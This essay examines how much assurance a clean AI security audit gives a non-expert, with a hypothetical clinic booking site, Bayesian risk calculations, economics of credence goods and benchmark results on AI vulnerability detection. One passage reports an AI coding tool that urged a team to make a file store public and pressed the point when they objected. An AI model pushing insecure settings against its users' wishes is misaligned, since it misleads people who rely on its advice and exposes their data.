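# How much assurance a non-expert gets when an AI audits their security

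## What an AI security audit is and who relies on it

In an AI security audit, a language model, or an agent built on one, searches program code, settings or a running system for security flaws. An agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and work through many steps by itself. Software teams use AI audits alongside older tools and human reviewers. Many people who now ask an AI whether something is secure have neither. Often an AI tool wrote all of their code from a description, a practice called vibe coding, and they cannot read it.

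For example, the owner of a small clinic has such a tool build a booking site. Patients create a login, pick a time and describe their complaint, and a database stores this information with their names and phone numbers. Before opening the site to patients, the owner types "is my app secure?" and a minute later gets the reply that the app requires a login, encrypts its connections and looks secure. That reply is a clean verdict, which is an audit's statement that it found nothing serious or that the system looks secure. The owner is a non-expert, meaning someone who cannot check for themselves whether a reported flaw is real or whether the audit missed one.

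The clinic is invented, but similar cases have been reported. In *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, the newsletter writer widal retells the Swiss developer Tobias Brunner's account of a patient management system that somebody built with a coding agent after watching a video. Within about thirty minutes, Brunner could read and change every patient's record. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) describe a live AI-built healthcare platform that exposed a large volume of customer information. They also cite figures from Lovable, a service that builds apps from plain-language descriptions, which reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026.

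### What the AI has in front of it

How much assurance the owner gets from a clean verdict depends first on how much of the site the AI examined. If the owner pasted some code into a chatbot, the model had only that code, without the site's other files, its database settings or the live site. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) describes a standing objection to judging code in such fragments, which is that the danger of one piece often depends on another, for instance on whether an earlier step has already cleaned what the user typed. The clinic's booking page could be faultless while the database behind it is exposed. The model's prose answer may not mention what it wasn't given.

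A coding agent can open a project's files itself, but how many it reads depends on the command. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a command named /security-review. Anthropic's help page, *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, describes the command as an analysis of the codebase that looks for common problems, such as faulty permission checks and typed input that the database runs as a command, and explains each issue. But */security-review*, a set of notes by the developer bostonaholic, says the command covers only changes that the user has not yet committed to the project's history. If that is right, an owner who runs it on a finished app gets a review of very little. A separate Anthropic plug-in is designed to send its reviewing model only what changed during the latest exchange.

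Anthropic also offers a scan of the whole codebase, in which several agents map the program, look for flaws and check one another's findings. For each finding, the report gives a severity, a confidence level, a way an attacker could exploit the flaw and a recommendation. A coverage section lists what the scan did and did not examine. Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can produce different findings.

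The clinic owner, though, is most likely to encounter an audit inside the service that built the app. Lovable runs automatic checks before an app goes live. They cover the database's access rules, any tools the app offers to outside AI assistants without a login, and packages (ready-made code by other people) with known security problems, but not the app's own code. The advanced checks cover that code, but they run only when somebody starts or schedules them and usually take 3 to 13 minutes. If the owner asks about security in the project chat, Lovable checks the database, replies, and starts the advanced checks in the background, so a reassuring reply can arrive before those checks finish. When a scan turns up nothing, the screen shows "No issues found". Lovable explains in its documentation that this message describes only the last scan and that the scanner cannot catch every risk.

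Replit, another app-building service, combines a language model with conventional scanning tools in its security scans. Replit's *Agent security scans* says that the scan reads only source code, and that a user who wants the running app examined needs a different test. It also says that a scan is not a complete security review.

Continuous scanners are meant for organisations with staff who can review the findings. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a tool that connects to a team's code on GitHub, a site where developers store their projects. The tool drafts a threat model (an account of where an attacker could get in and which data matter), scans the existing code and can then scan new changes. Before it reports a suspected flaw, it tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated environment. OpenAI advises customers to begin with a few projects and a dedicated group of reviewers, which a clinic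 does not have. Settings that exist only in a hosting account's control panel are also not in the code the tool scans.

With a home network or an email account, there is usually no code to examine. The user describes a router or asks about a website, and the model answers from general knowledge, sometimes with a web search. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, found 14,727 prompts about digital security and privacy in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Some asked for a verdict, such as whether a named shopping app was safe. The researchers also put 270 requests for advice to five models, ten times each. AI graders scored the answers against checklists that the researchers had reviewed. The best performer, GPT 5.5, averaged at least 7 out of 10 on 98% of the requests. The general advice is therefore good, but the scores don't show whether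 the person asking is secure, because the checklists couldn't cover details the person left out, such as a router that still has its factory password. Kim and colleagues also point out that on a public forum other members challenge and correct an answer, whereas a chatbot replies to one person in private.

### One flaw and the words for it

Suppose the clinic's database lets any logged-in user read every record. The booking page shows patients only their own appointments, so the owner sees nothing wrong when testing it. But the page runs in the patient's browser and gets its data by sending requests to the database. A patient can write such a request by hand, leave out the filter that limits it to their own records, and receive everyone's records.

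This is a vulnerability, a mistake in software or settings that lets someone do what the owner did not intend to allow. Many databases support row-level security, which uses rules to decide who may read or change each row. If the rule on the patient table gives access to everyone with a login, the flaw is in the settings and is called a misconfiguration. If the rules are sound but the clinic's server fetches records with full privileges and never checks whose they are, the flaw is in the code. Security specialists call both broken access control, which Deng and colleagues found in 64% of the 200 live AI-built apps they audited, more than any other category.

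A misconfiguration can also be a default that nobody changed. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from four companies, about 5,000 of them containing sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made an app public unless its maker switched it to private. Replit and Base44, two of the companies, answered that a public app is not in itself a security flaw, and Base44 added that owners had deliberately made two of the apps public. Their objection is reasonable, because whether a setting is a mistake depends on what the owner wanted, and an audit cannot determine that from the setting alone.

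Audit reports often cite two catalogues, CWE and CVE. The CWE list (Common Weakness Enumeration) names over 900 types of mistake, and the clinic's flaw could go under "missing authorization". The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has one record for each publicly disclosed flaw, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw closely related to the clinic's, in which row-level rules in Lovable-built sites were so weak that attackers could read or write database tables without logging in. It rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. The clinic's own site will have no CVE record, since nobody has disclosed a flaw in it. "No known vulnerabilities" in a report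 may mean only that the packages inside the app match no CVE record.

A static analyser is a conventional tool that checks code or settings against fixed rules without running them. It can easily flag a table that has no row-level rules, but it has more difficulty with a rule that admits every logged-in user, because that rule is right for a table of opening hours but wrong for a table of patients. A penetration test attacks the running app with real requests, as an intruder would. At the clinic, the tester would open two patient accounts and try to fetch one patient's record while logged in as the other. Getting the record would prove the flaw exists, while failing to get it would show only that this attempt didn't work.

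### Verdicts set against the truth

Any verdict can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. The counts below are made up, for 1,000 apps like the clinic's.

| | The app has a serious flaw | The app has no serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **The audit reports a serious flaw** | Correct finding: 300 | False positive (false alarm): 60 |
| **The audit gives a clean verdict** | False negative (miss): 100 | Correct clean verdict: 540 |

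The base rate is the share of apps that have a serious flaw before any audit, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. Recall is the share of real flaws that the audit reports, 300 of 400, or 75%; the other 100 are misses. Precision is the share of the audit's findings that are real, 300 of 360, or about 83%. The false positive rate is the share of sound apps that the audit wrongly flags, 60 of 600, or 10%. A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision, because when flaws are rare, most of the audit's findings can still be false alarms.

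Counting by app can hide missed flaws. If an app has four serious flaws and the audit reports three, the app still falls in the top left cell, even though one flaw remains open. Many studies therefore count individual flaws, which lets them report recall and precision. This method has no natural false positive rate, because calculating one would require counting the flaws an app doesn't have.

Real base rates for apps like the clinic's look higher than the made-up 40%. Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the 200 apps they audited with a combination of AI and human checking. Any flaws the audit missed could only raise that figure. However, the figure includes minor flaws, and the apps all had publicly available code and were built with one of two tools, so it does not apply directly to the clinic.

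### Why a non-expert's position is different

AI audits do find real flaws, and a correct finding helps the clinic owner as much as anyone. But the owner is at a disadvantage when the audit is wrong. A false alarm refers to a specific file, rule or request that supposedly works, so someone with the skill can check it. Deng and colleagues began with 2,125 distinct candidate flaws from their AI auditors. An automated check discarded 838, and two authors with security expertise inspected the code and the live site for the remaining 1,287 and rejected another 101. The owner could not have done that checking. A false alarm may still come to light if, for example, the owner hires a developer who looks at the supposed flaw and finds nothing to repair, but by then the owner has lost some time and perhaps paid a fee.

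When an audit misses a vulnerability, the owner sees the same clean verdict as when the site is secure, and the site takes bookings just as well in either case. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) states the general problem that a system with no known vulnerability might be secure, or might have one that nobody has found yet. An attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. The owner learns of the missed vulnerability when someone exploits it, and possibly not even then, since a patient who copies the whole database table leaves it unchanged.

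Developers face the same uncertainty, but they can read the coverage section of a report, notice that the scan skipped the database rules, and examine those themselves. They can also challenge bad advice, whereas the clinic owner would have no grounds to refuse it. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) describe an AI tool that advised their team at the consultancy Thoughtworks to make a file store public. When the team objected, the tool replied that every company does it, and it offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused.

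Developers may not use this advantage often. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, write only that experienced developers *may* be able to inspect and validate generated code, and their caution seems justified. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports coding sessions in which none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompts, and only 2 caught security issues that nobody had pointed out to them. This held across experience levels.

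Much of the engineering in current tools goes into reducing false alarms, which makes sense for busy teams. To do this, OpenAI's tool tries to reproduce each flaw, and Anthropic's scan uses agents to check the findings. Neither step finds flaws that the first search missed, and a strict filter can also reject real ones. Anthropic warns that its tool for re-checking lists of findings is more likely to reject a real finding if the list describes it in only a few words.

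The tools also leave some judgements to the user. Lovable lets the owner dismiss a finding with a reason such as "This is intended" or "This is wrong". Anthropic lets users add notes about the system to its scan, but warns that a wrong statement can hide a vulnerability. Repairs also require judgement. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* quotes a report in which the software company 1Password argues that, for complex flaws, judging a repair often takes at least as much understanding as writing one.

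In its marketing, Lovable tells people who build alone that they do not need to know what row-level security policies are or how to audit a database. In its documentation, it says that they remain responsible for their app's security and should consider a review by a security professional if the app handles sensitive data. That advice clearly applies to a database of patients' complaints.

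## What a clean result can prove in principle

A clean verdict is some evidence that the clinic's site is secure, even though the owner cannot check it. The strength of that evidence depends on the base rate *b*, on the chance *r* that the audit flags an app with a serious flaw, and on the chance *f* that it flags a sound one. An audit flags an app when it reports at least one serious flaw.

Take a large number of apps like the clinic's. A share *b* of them have a serious flaw, and the audit misses a share 1−*r* of those, so *b*(1−*r*) of all the apps are flawed and get a clean verdict anyway. The sound apps make up 1−*b* of the total, and the audit passes 1−*f* of those, so (1−*b*)(1−*f*) are sound and get a clean verdict. An owner with a clean verdict has an app from one of these two groups. The chance that the app is flawed is therefore

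*b*(1−*r*) / [*b*(1−*r*) + (1−*b*)(1−*f*)]

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the risk that remains after a clean verdict. With the invented counts of 100 misses and 540 correct clean verdicts, that risk is 100 in 640, or about 16%, down from 40% before the audit.

Less favourable inputs give a very different answer. Suppose that 60% of apps have a serious flaw and that the audit flags 35% of the flawed apps and 30% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 apps, it passes 390 of the 600 flawed ones and 280 of the 400 sound ones. The risk after a clean verdict is 390 in 670, or 58%. The owner has learned almost nothing, because this audit flags flawed apps hardly more often than sound ones. The table repeats the calculation for better audits and for other base rates, with *f* at 30% throughout.

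| Chance that the audit flags a flawed app (*r*) | Risk after a clean verdict, base rate 10% | Base rate 60% | Base rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 9% | 58% | 89% |
| 0.63 | 6% | 44% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 18% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 2% | 11% |

These inputs are illustrative, although the last column is close to the 91% that Deng and colleagues found when they also counted minor flaws. The owner reads the same sentence, "your app looks secure", in all twelve cases. At a base rate of 60%, an app still has a 44% risk of being flawed after a clean verdict from an audit that catches 63% of flawed apps. The large gains come when the audit already catches most flawed apps, because the risk depends on the share it misses, and that share falls tenfold as the catch rate rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

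False alarms have a smaller effect here. At a base rate of 60% and *r* = 0.63, cutting *f* from 30% to 5% lowers the risk after a clean verdict from 44% to 37%. But if the filter that removes false alarms also discards enough real findings to lower *r* to 0.50, the risk returns to 44%.

### When an app has several flaws

The formula treats an app as either flawed or sound. Suppose instead that the clinic's site has five serious flaws, and that the audit has a 63% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It then has about a 10% chance (0.63⁵) of finding all five, and misses 5 × 0.37 = 1.85 flaws on average. If its chance of finding each flaw is 90%, it finds all five 59% of the time and misses 0.5 flaws on average.

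A clean audit is better evidence that an app is secure than having fixed everything an audit found. If an app has five flaws and an audit has a 0.63 chance of finding each one, it would miss all five only 0.7% of the time. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against there being five such flaws, though much weaker evidence against there being one. But if the same audit does find some of the five, and the owner successfully fixes everything it found, there is still about a 90% chance that at least one remains. Finding flaws also shows that whoever or whatever built the app makes serious mistakes.

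A second audit of the repaired app will often come back clean because the repairs removed the flaws that the AI could recognise. Any that remain are flaws it has already missed once, so how much more assurance the owner gets depends on whether the AI misses different flaws from one run to the next.

The assumption of independence is convenient but probably wrong. An audit that doesn't cover the database rules misses every flaw in them. In the extreme case, the audit finds either all five flaws (63% of the time) or none (37%). The average number left is still 1.85, but a clean verdict becomes far weaker evidence, because more than a third of apps with five such flaws would get one.

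The number five is invented too, and nobody knows the real number for a given app. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply is in practice unlimited for modern deployed software. Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Spring therefore recommends repairing flaws quickly and building systems that withstand a breach, rather than searching for the last remaining flaw. That advice fits an operating system better than a booking site. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not prevent anyone from establishing whether one patient can read another's record in this particular app.

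The flaws that remain matter because an attacker may need only one of them. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, gives the example of a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker with 1,000 hours finds about one bug. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, which is 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug. (Anderson prints 100,000 and 10%, which do not follow from the stated inputs, but the argument works with either pair.) One solution Anderson mentions is to make the security-critical part small enough that people can find all its bugs. A clinic's access rules might be that small, but the hosting service and the packages underneath them are not.

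### Months without an incident

The owner may also think the site is secure because it has taken thousands of bookings and nothing has gone wrong. Statisticians have a rule for such cases, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If none of *n* patients has had the complication after the operation, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

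The 3 comes from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1−*p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, which is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who has found no typos in 20 pages and can conclude only that fewer than 15% of pages have one. After 200 clean pages the limit falls to 1.5%, and no number of clean pages can bring it to zero.

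By this rule, 3,000 visits in which no patient saw another's record would put the rate of such accidents at no more than about 1 in 1,000 visits. That is a fair conclusion about ordinary visits, but it does not cover a patient who writes a request by hand and leaves out the filter, because the 3,000 visits included no such request. If the access rule is wrong, that request succeeds every time. The rule of three needs trials that resemble the future cases, and an attacker chooses inputs because they are unusual. The owner also can't apply the rule of three to the audit itself, because a model that reads 300 files and reports nothing has not run 300 random trials, so the 1% limit the rule would give is meaningless.

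Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, examined how far reliability statistics apply to security. Engineers can often measure reliability against hours of use, because a system in use can always fail by accident. But a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, however weak it is. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security against the attacker's effort instead, including money, skill and time, and they counted bribing the staff as an attack. By that measure, the clinic's quiet months are evidence of security only in proportion to the effort someone put into breaking in, which may have been none.

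The calculation with Bayes' rule also works when attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reject the general claim that probability cannot be applied to security failures because people cause them on purpose. They recall a similar claim made about software failures twenty years earlier, and think both are mistaken about the kind of uncertainty involved. Their point applies here because the 44% risk describes what an owner can reasonably believe about an app of this kind after a clean verdict. It does not predict how often attackers will strike or assume that they behave randomly.

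Some security tests consist of many random trials. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for signs of a fault, such as a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology to estimate what a fuzzer has not yet found. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest use the species they have seen only once or twice to estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species. Böhme applied the same reasoning to program behaviour and tested it by running a well-known fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. A fuzzing run that finds nothing can therefore support an estimate of the chance that this fuzzer's next input will expose a flaw, but only a flaw of a type it can detect. A fuzzer that watches for crashes would miss a database that returns the wrong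 patient's record without crashing.

### What observation can show, and what a proof can

In the *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing is a good way to show that bugs are present but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He wanted programmers to construct a proof of correctness alongside the program. Gary McGraw later made the same point about security assessments with a joke "badness-o-meter", described in the security newsletter tl;dr sec as a dial that runs from terrible security to "we don't know".

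Herley attributes the asymmetry to security being about the future, where a prediction that something will happen cannot be proven wrong if it has no deadline. If an audit warns that someone will break into the clinic's site, a breach would confirm the warning, but no number of years without a breach would refute it. A breach would refute a clean verdict, but no number of years without one would prove it right, so only the event the owner wanted to prevent could settle the question.

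Herley mainly applies this argument to security advice. An attack can disprove the claim that a set of measures is enough, but no observation can disprove the claim that a measure is *necessary*. That would take a system that lacks the measure and is known to be secure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley reports using a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that does not disprove the rule that passwords must be longer. New attacks therefore add measures to the list, and no observation removes any. The argument applies to an AI audit's findings as well as its clean verdicts. A finding that comes with a working attack can be checked, but a warning that the clinic "is not secure without" some extra layer of protection may never be checkable, and a non-expert has no way to rank a page of such warnings.

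A narrower claim avoids this problem. Herley accepts that people can observe whether a system meets a defined set of goals, but not that the goals are sufficient. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes a format for narrow claims, the assurance case, which may assert that the code does not contain specific weaknesses and then sets out the evidence and assumptions behind that assertion. For the clinic, one claim might be that a patient who removes the filter from a request still receives only their own records, which a developer can test in a few minutes.

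Testing can even settle a narrow claim completely if there are few enough cases. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra allowed for this in another essay, since a tester can try everything on a function that accepts only a limited number of inputs. Suppose the clinic's database has four tables and the site distinguishes between patients, staff and visitors without a login. With four possible actions (read, add, change and delete), there are 48 combinations, and a tester could try them all. The tester would still be assuming that the database treats one patient's rows like another's.

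Formal proof can sometimes cover every case when there are too many to test. The prover writes a mathematical model of the program, the properties it should have and the assumptions about its surroundings, then derives the properties by logic. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes the result as a guarantee that *these* properties hold in *this* model if *these* assumptions are met. A leading example is seL4, a small operating system core with 8,700 lines of code and about 200,000 lines of proof. Researchers proved that it keeps information confidential. Spectre, an attack that uses tiny differences in processor timing to uncover secrets, appeared four years later. The proof was correct, but its model of the machine left out timing.

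CompCert shows how much assurance such a proof can still give. It is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its developers proved that it translates correctly. *The HACMS program* recounts how John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. Regehr's team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could not make the proved part produce wrong code. Every other compiler they tested did produce wrong code.

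Proving a narrow claim doesn't show that anyone listed the right threats. In 2018 Google gave Android phones a tool for cropping images, and in 2023 researchers found that the tool only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left the data in the file. Anyone who had cropped a card number out of a picture and then shared the picture had shared the number too. Böhme uses the case to show that people may recognise a requirement only after someone has exploited its absence. At the clinic, a proof that the database rules confine each patient to their own rows would not cover a server that uses full privileges to bypass those rules, or a receptionist who gives away a password.

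### Why the market corrects false clean verdicts slowly

Economists call a service a *credence good* when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot tell even afterwards whether they got it. Buyers therefore often can't learn from experience which sellers to avoid, as a diner can after a poor meal. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes overtreatment (an expensive repair where a cheap one would do), overcharging (a bill for work that nobody did) and undertreatment (a cheap fix for a problem that needed a thorough one). A false clean result from a security audit most resembles undertreatment.

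Their analysis shows that prices and competition can keep experts honest under certain conditions. One is that the customer can verify which treatment they received, or the expert is liable if it was insufficient. A driver who pays only if the car runs properly is well protected against undertreatment. The clinic owner has little protection, because a leaking database runs as smoothly as a secure one. The app-building service may also have made the owner responsible for security, as Lovable's documentation does. An account of what the audit examined helps with verification, but the owner still has to know whether it examined the right things.

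Even a breach does not prove that the audit was done badly. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The pain does not prove that the dentist was careless. Similarly, an intruder at the clinic might have used a stolen staff login or a feature that the owner added after the audit.

Owners' experiences reveal little about how good an audit is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 1,000 owners receive clean verdicts from an audit with *r* = 0.63, at a base rate of 60% and with *f* at 30%, so that about 440 of their apps have a serious flaw. If one flawed app in twenty suffers a breach within a year that its owner notices, 22 owners discover the problem and 978 have no complaint. With a much better audit, at *r* = 0.9, about 180 of the 1,000 apps are flawed, 9 owners discover it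 and 991 have no complaint. Someone who asked owners which audit to trust would hear nearly the same praise for both. By contrast, a developer who wastes an hour on a false alarm can complain to the vendor the same day, which gives vendors a commercial reason to work on false alarms first.

Much of the economic literature concerns deliberate cheating. *Information security as a credence good* (Ke, Hui and Yue, 2013) considers companies that manage security for other organisations and could misrepresent a client's vulnerabilities for profit. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) concludes from a mathematical model that competition does not eliminate fraud in such markets. These results apply only partly to a language model that overlooks a flaw, since an oversight is not fraud. *The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) fits this case better,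 as it hypothesises that neither the buyer nor the seller of security has enough information to judge its quality. A dishonest mechanic knows which part was sound, but the company that sells an AI audit does not know which flaws it missed in the clinic's site, so it cannot warn the owner about them.

The lack of feedback affects what vendors build. In their work on the economics of information security, Anderson and Moore observe that most users cannot tell what is vulnerable, so the market does not reward developers for making their code stronger. A vendor that spent heavily on raising *r* would have the same problem, because its customers would see fewer clean verdicts, but each would look the same as before. Researchers can tell a good audit from a poor one without waiting for breaches, by running both on software whose flaws they already know.

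## Tests on software whose flaws are already known

Researchers usually start with an old version of a real program in which someone later found and documented a vulnerability. They hide the documentation and the repair, ask an AI to audit the old version, and check whether its report describes the documented flaw. They repeat this over many cases to measure the AI's recall, which is the share of known flaws it finds. Some researchers instead plant new flaws in real programs, so that the repair cannot have been in the AI's training data.

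### What the strongest agents find

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced a vulnerability into a widely used program such as the Firefox browser (or, in seven cases, had failed to remove one). Each model ran as an agent and received the change, its author's short description and the program's full source code, but had no internet access and no information about the flaw. Another model then compared the findings with the documented cause. It gave credit only if a finding explained what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which safeguard is missing, so a vague warning about the right line did not count.

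| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Missed, with other findings reported | Missed, with an empty report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 (78.1%) | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 (76.2%) | 49 | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 (74.7%) | 66 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 (74.0%) | 63 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 (59.2%) | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 (55.8%) | 76 | 41 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 (55.5%) | 76 | 42 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 (32.5%) | 126 | 53 |

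The four leaders each found about three quarters of the flaws, and the differences among them are too small to rank them. Models are improving fast between versions. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only 4 that GPT-5.6 sol found. But all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses were independent, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would be about 1 in 5,000, and together they would almost certainly have found every flaw. Some flaws are evidently hard for every model, and a second audit by another AI does little to catch them.

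The models found nearly three-quarters of the flaws in which a program misuses its memory, but only about half of the logic errors, in which the program runs as written but the code tells it to do the wrong thing. The clinic's flaw resembles a logic error. The models also found about 70% of flaws whose cause lay in one file, but under 40% of those whose cause was spread across five or more.

These agents received a code change of limited size that almost always included a faulty file, whereas the clinic owner's agent would first have to find the right file in a finished app. The test agents therefore had an advantage, but a booking site is far smaller than a browser, so it is hard to say which audit would find a larger share of the flaws.

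When the best models miss a flaw, they usually still report other problems. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 69 flaws but returned an empty report for only 6 of them. In 68% of the misses across the eight models, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. In one nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, the program could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. All eight agents reported a problem in that file, but four wrongly said that the program never released the memory. A developer might notice the real problem while investigating the reported one, but the clinic owner would probably tell the AI to fix what it had reported and then believe that the site was secure. An owner who reads only the first finding would do even worse, because Opus 5.5 listed the right one first in only about half of the cases.

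### Finding every flaw in a project

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to auditing a whole app. They planted flaws in real open-source projects and gave eleven agents a description of the system and of who might attack it, but did not tell them the type, location or number of the flaws. An agent passed a task if its repairs blocked the researchers' attacks and the program still worked. On a single attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67% of the 250 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 64%. There were 20 tasks that no agent ever passed.

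Recall is probably higher than these pass rates, because an attempt also counts as a failure if the agent finds the flaw but repairs it badly, or if the model's safety filter declines the request. Flaws in login and session code, which any web app with patient accounts depends on, were among the hardest, with a pass rate of 60% for the best agent and 47% for the average one.

When Opus 5.5 had four attempts at each task, at least one succeeded on 79% of the tasks. The extra attempts are less useful to a non-expert than to the researchers, who had a program that checked which attempts had worked. On 66 of the 250 tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and an owner who received four different sets of repairs would have no such program to help choose among them.

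*SecProbe* (2026) reports much lower results under strict grading, which requires every flaw to be gone. The best model, GLM 5.3, passed 28% of the runs on the 353 tasks, compared with 42% on CWE-bench. According to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, language models wrote the programs in SecProbe, which makes them less like established software but perhaps more like the clinic's site. The agents improved most of the programs, raising the average score from 44.5 to between 51 and 76, depending on the agent. So a project can become noticeably safer during an audit and still fail the test.

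OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes an older test that separates finding flaws from repairing them in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6%, when the benchmark appeared in February 2026. When asked to attack the contracts, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the benchmark's conclusion that finding flaws is the main bottleneck. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the 45.6% is mostly of historical interest.

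The explanation for the gap may still apply even if the score no longer does. An attacking agent can keep trying until the money moves, which confirms that the attack worked. An auditing agent gets no such signal when it has found everything, and OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stopped after identifying a single issue. So if the clinic's site has five serious flaws, the agent may report only one because it stopped looking after finding it.

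### Four WordPress plugins

The experiment by Neef and colleagues is smaller and uses older models, but it is closer to the clinic owner's situation. It tested web software, and the researchers used the commercial models through basic subscriptions at about €20 a month. They chose four plugins (add-ons) for WordPress, which runs over 40% of all websites. Each had a recently published flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in. One let an outsider reach restricted files, one let typed input run as a database command, one let an outsider run commands on the server, and one let a visitor plant a script in a comment.

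Six models audited each plugin with five prompts in three rounds, producing 360 reports and more than 1,600 findings. The shortest prompt began "Find vuln." Two others asked for any flaw on a standard list of ten common categories, and the last two named the type of flaw the plugin had. Two of the researchers then checked whether each report described the known flaw.

| Model | Reports that described the known flaw | Same outcome in all three rounds |
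|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows how often a model gave the same result in all three rounds with the same plugin and prompt. Gemini was the most consistent, partly because it missed the same flaws each time. Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in exactly 35% of its reports in every round, yet its result changed between rounds for half of the plugin and prompt combinations. A model's average can therefore stay steady even when its result for any particular app is close to a coin toss.

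Naming the type of flaw generally helped. The short prompt that did so gave the best results for three of the six models, and the specific prompts also led to fewer unrelated findings from the models that usually reported the most. Longer instructions made little difference overall. A question like "Is my app secure?" is closer to the prompt "Find vuln." than to any of the prompts that did well. A non-expert doesn't know which type of flaw to name, but Neef and colleagues point out that anyone can repeat the same request for each of the most common types.

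No model found the planted-script flaw in the plugin Responsive Lightbox in any of 90 attempts. The plugin can process links in visitors' comments. It rewrites part of each link and escapes the text it inserts, replacing characters such as quotation marks with harmless codes so that a browser displays the text instead of running it. The models that examined this line of code concluded from the escaping that an attack was impossible. But the plugin rewrites the link with a search-and-replace on text that is already clean, which can turn harmless text back into code that runs in the browser of whoever reads the comment.

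The researchers confirmed that the published attack worked on the version they had given the models. The attack requires a setting that is off by default, and they suggest that some models may also have missed the flaw because they disregarded the code that depends on that setting. An AI auditing the clinic's site could make a similar mistake if it concluded that the patient records are safe because every request requires a login.

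### Conventional scanners and human reviewers

An AI audit that finds half the flaws may still be the best the owner can get. Neef and colleagues also ran the free edition of Semgrep, a widely used static analyser, on the four plugins, and it found none of the known flaws. It reported between four and eight other issues in three of the plugins and nothing in the fourth, which had more than 60,000 active installations and let outsiders send commands to its database. The researchers note that better rules might have improved its results.

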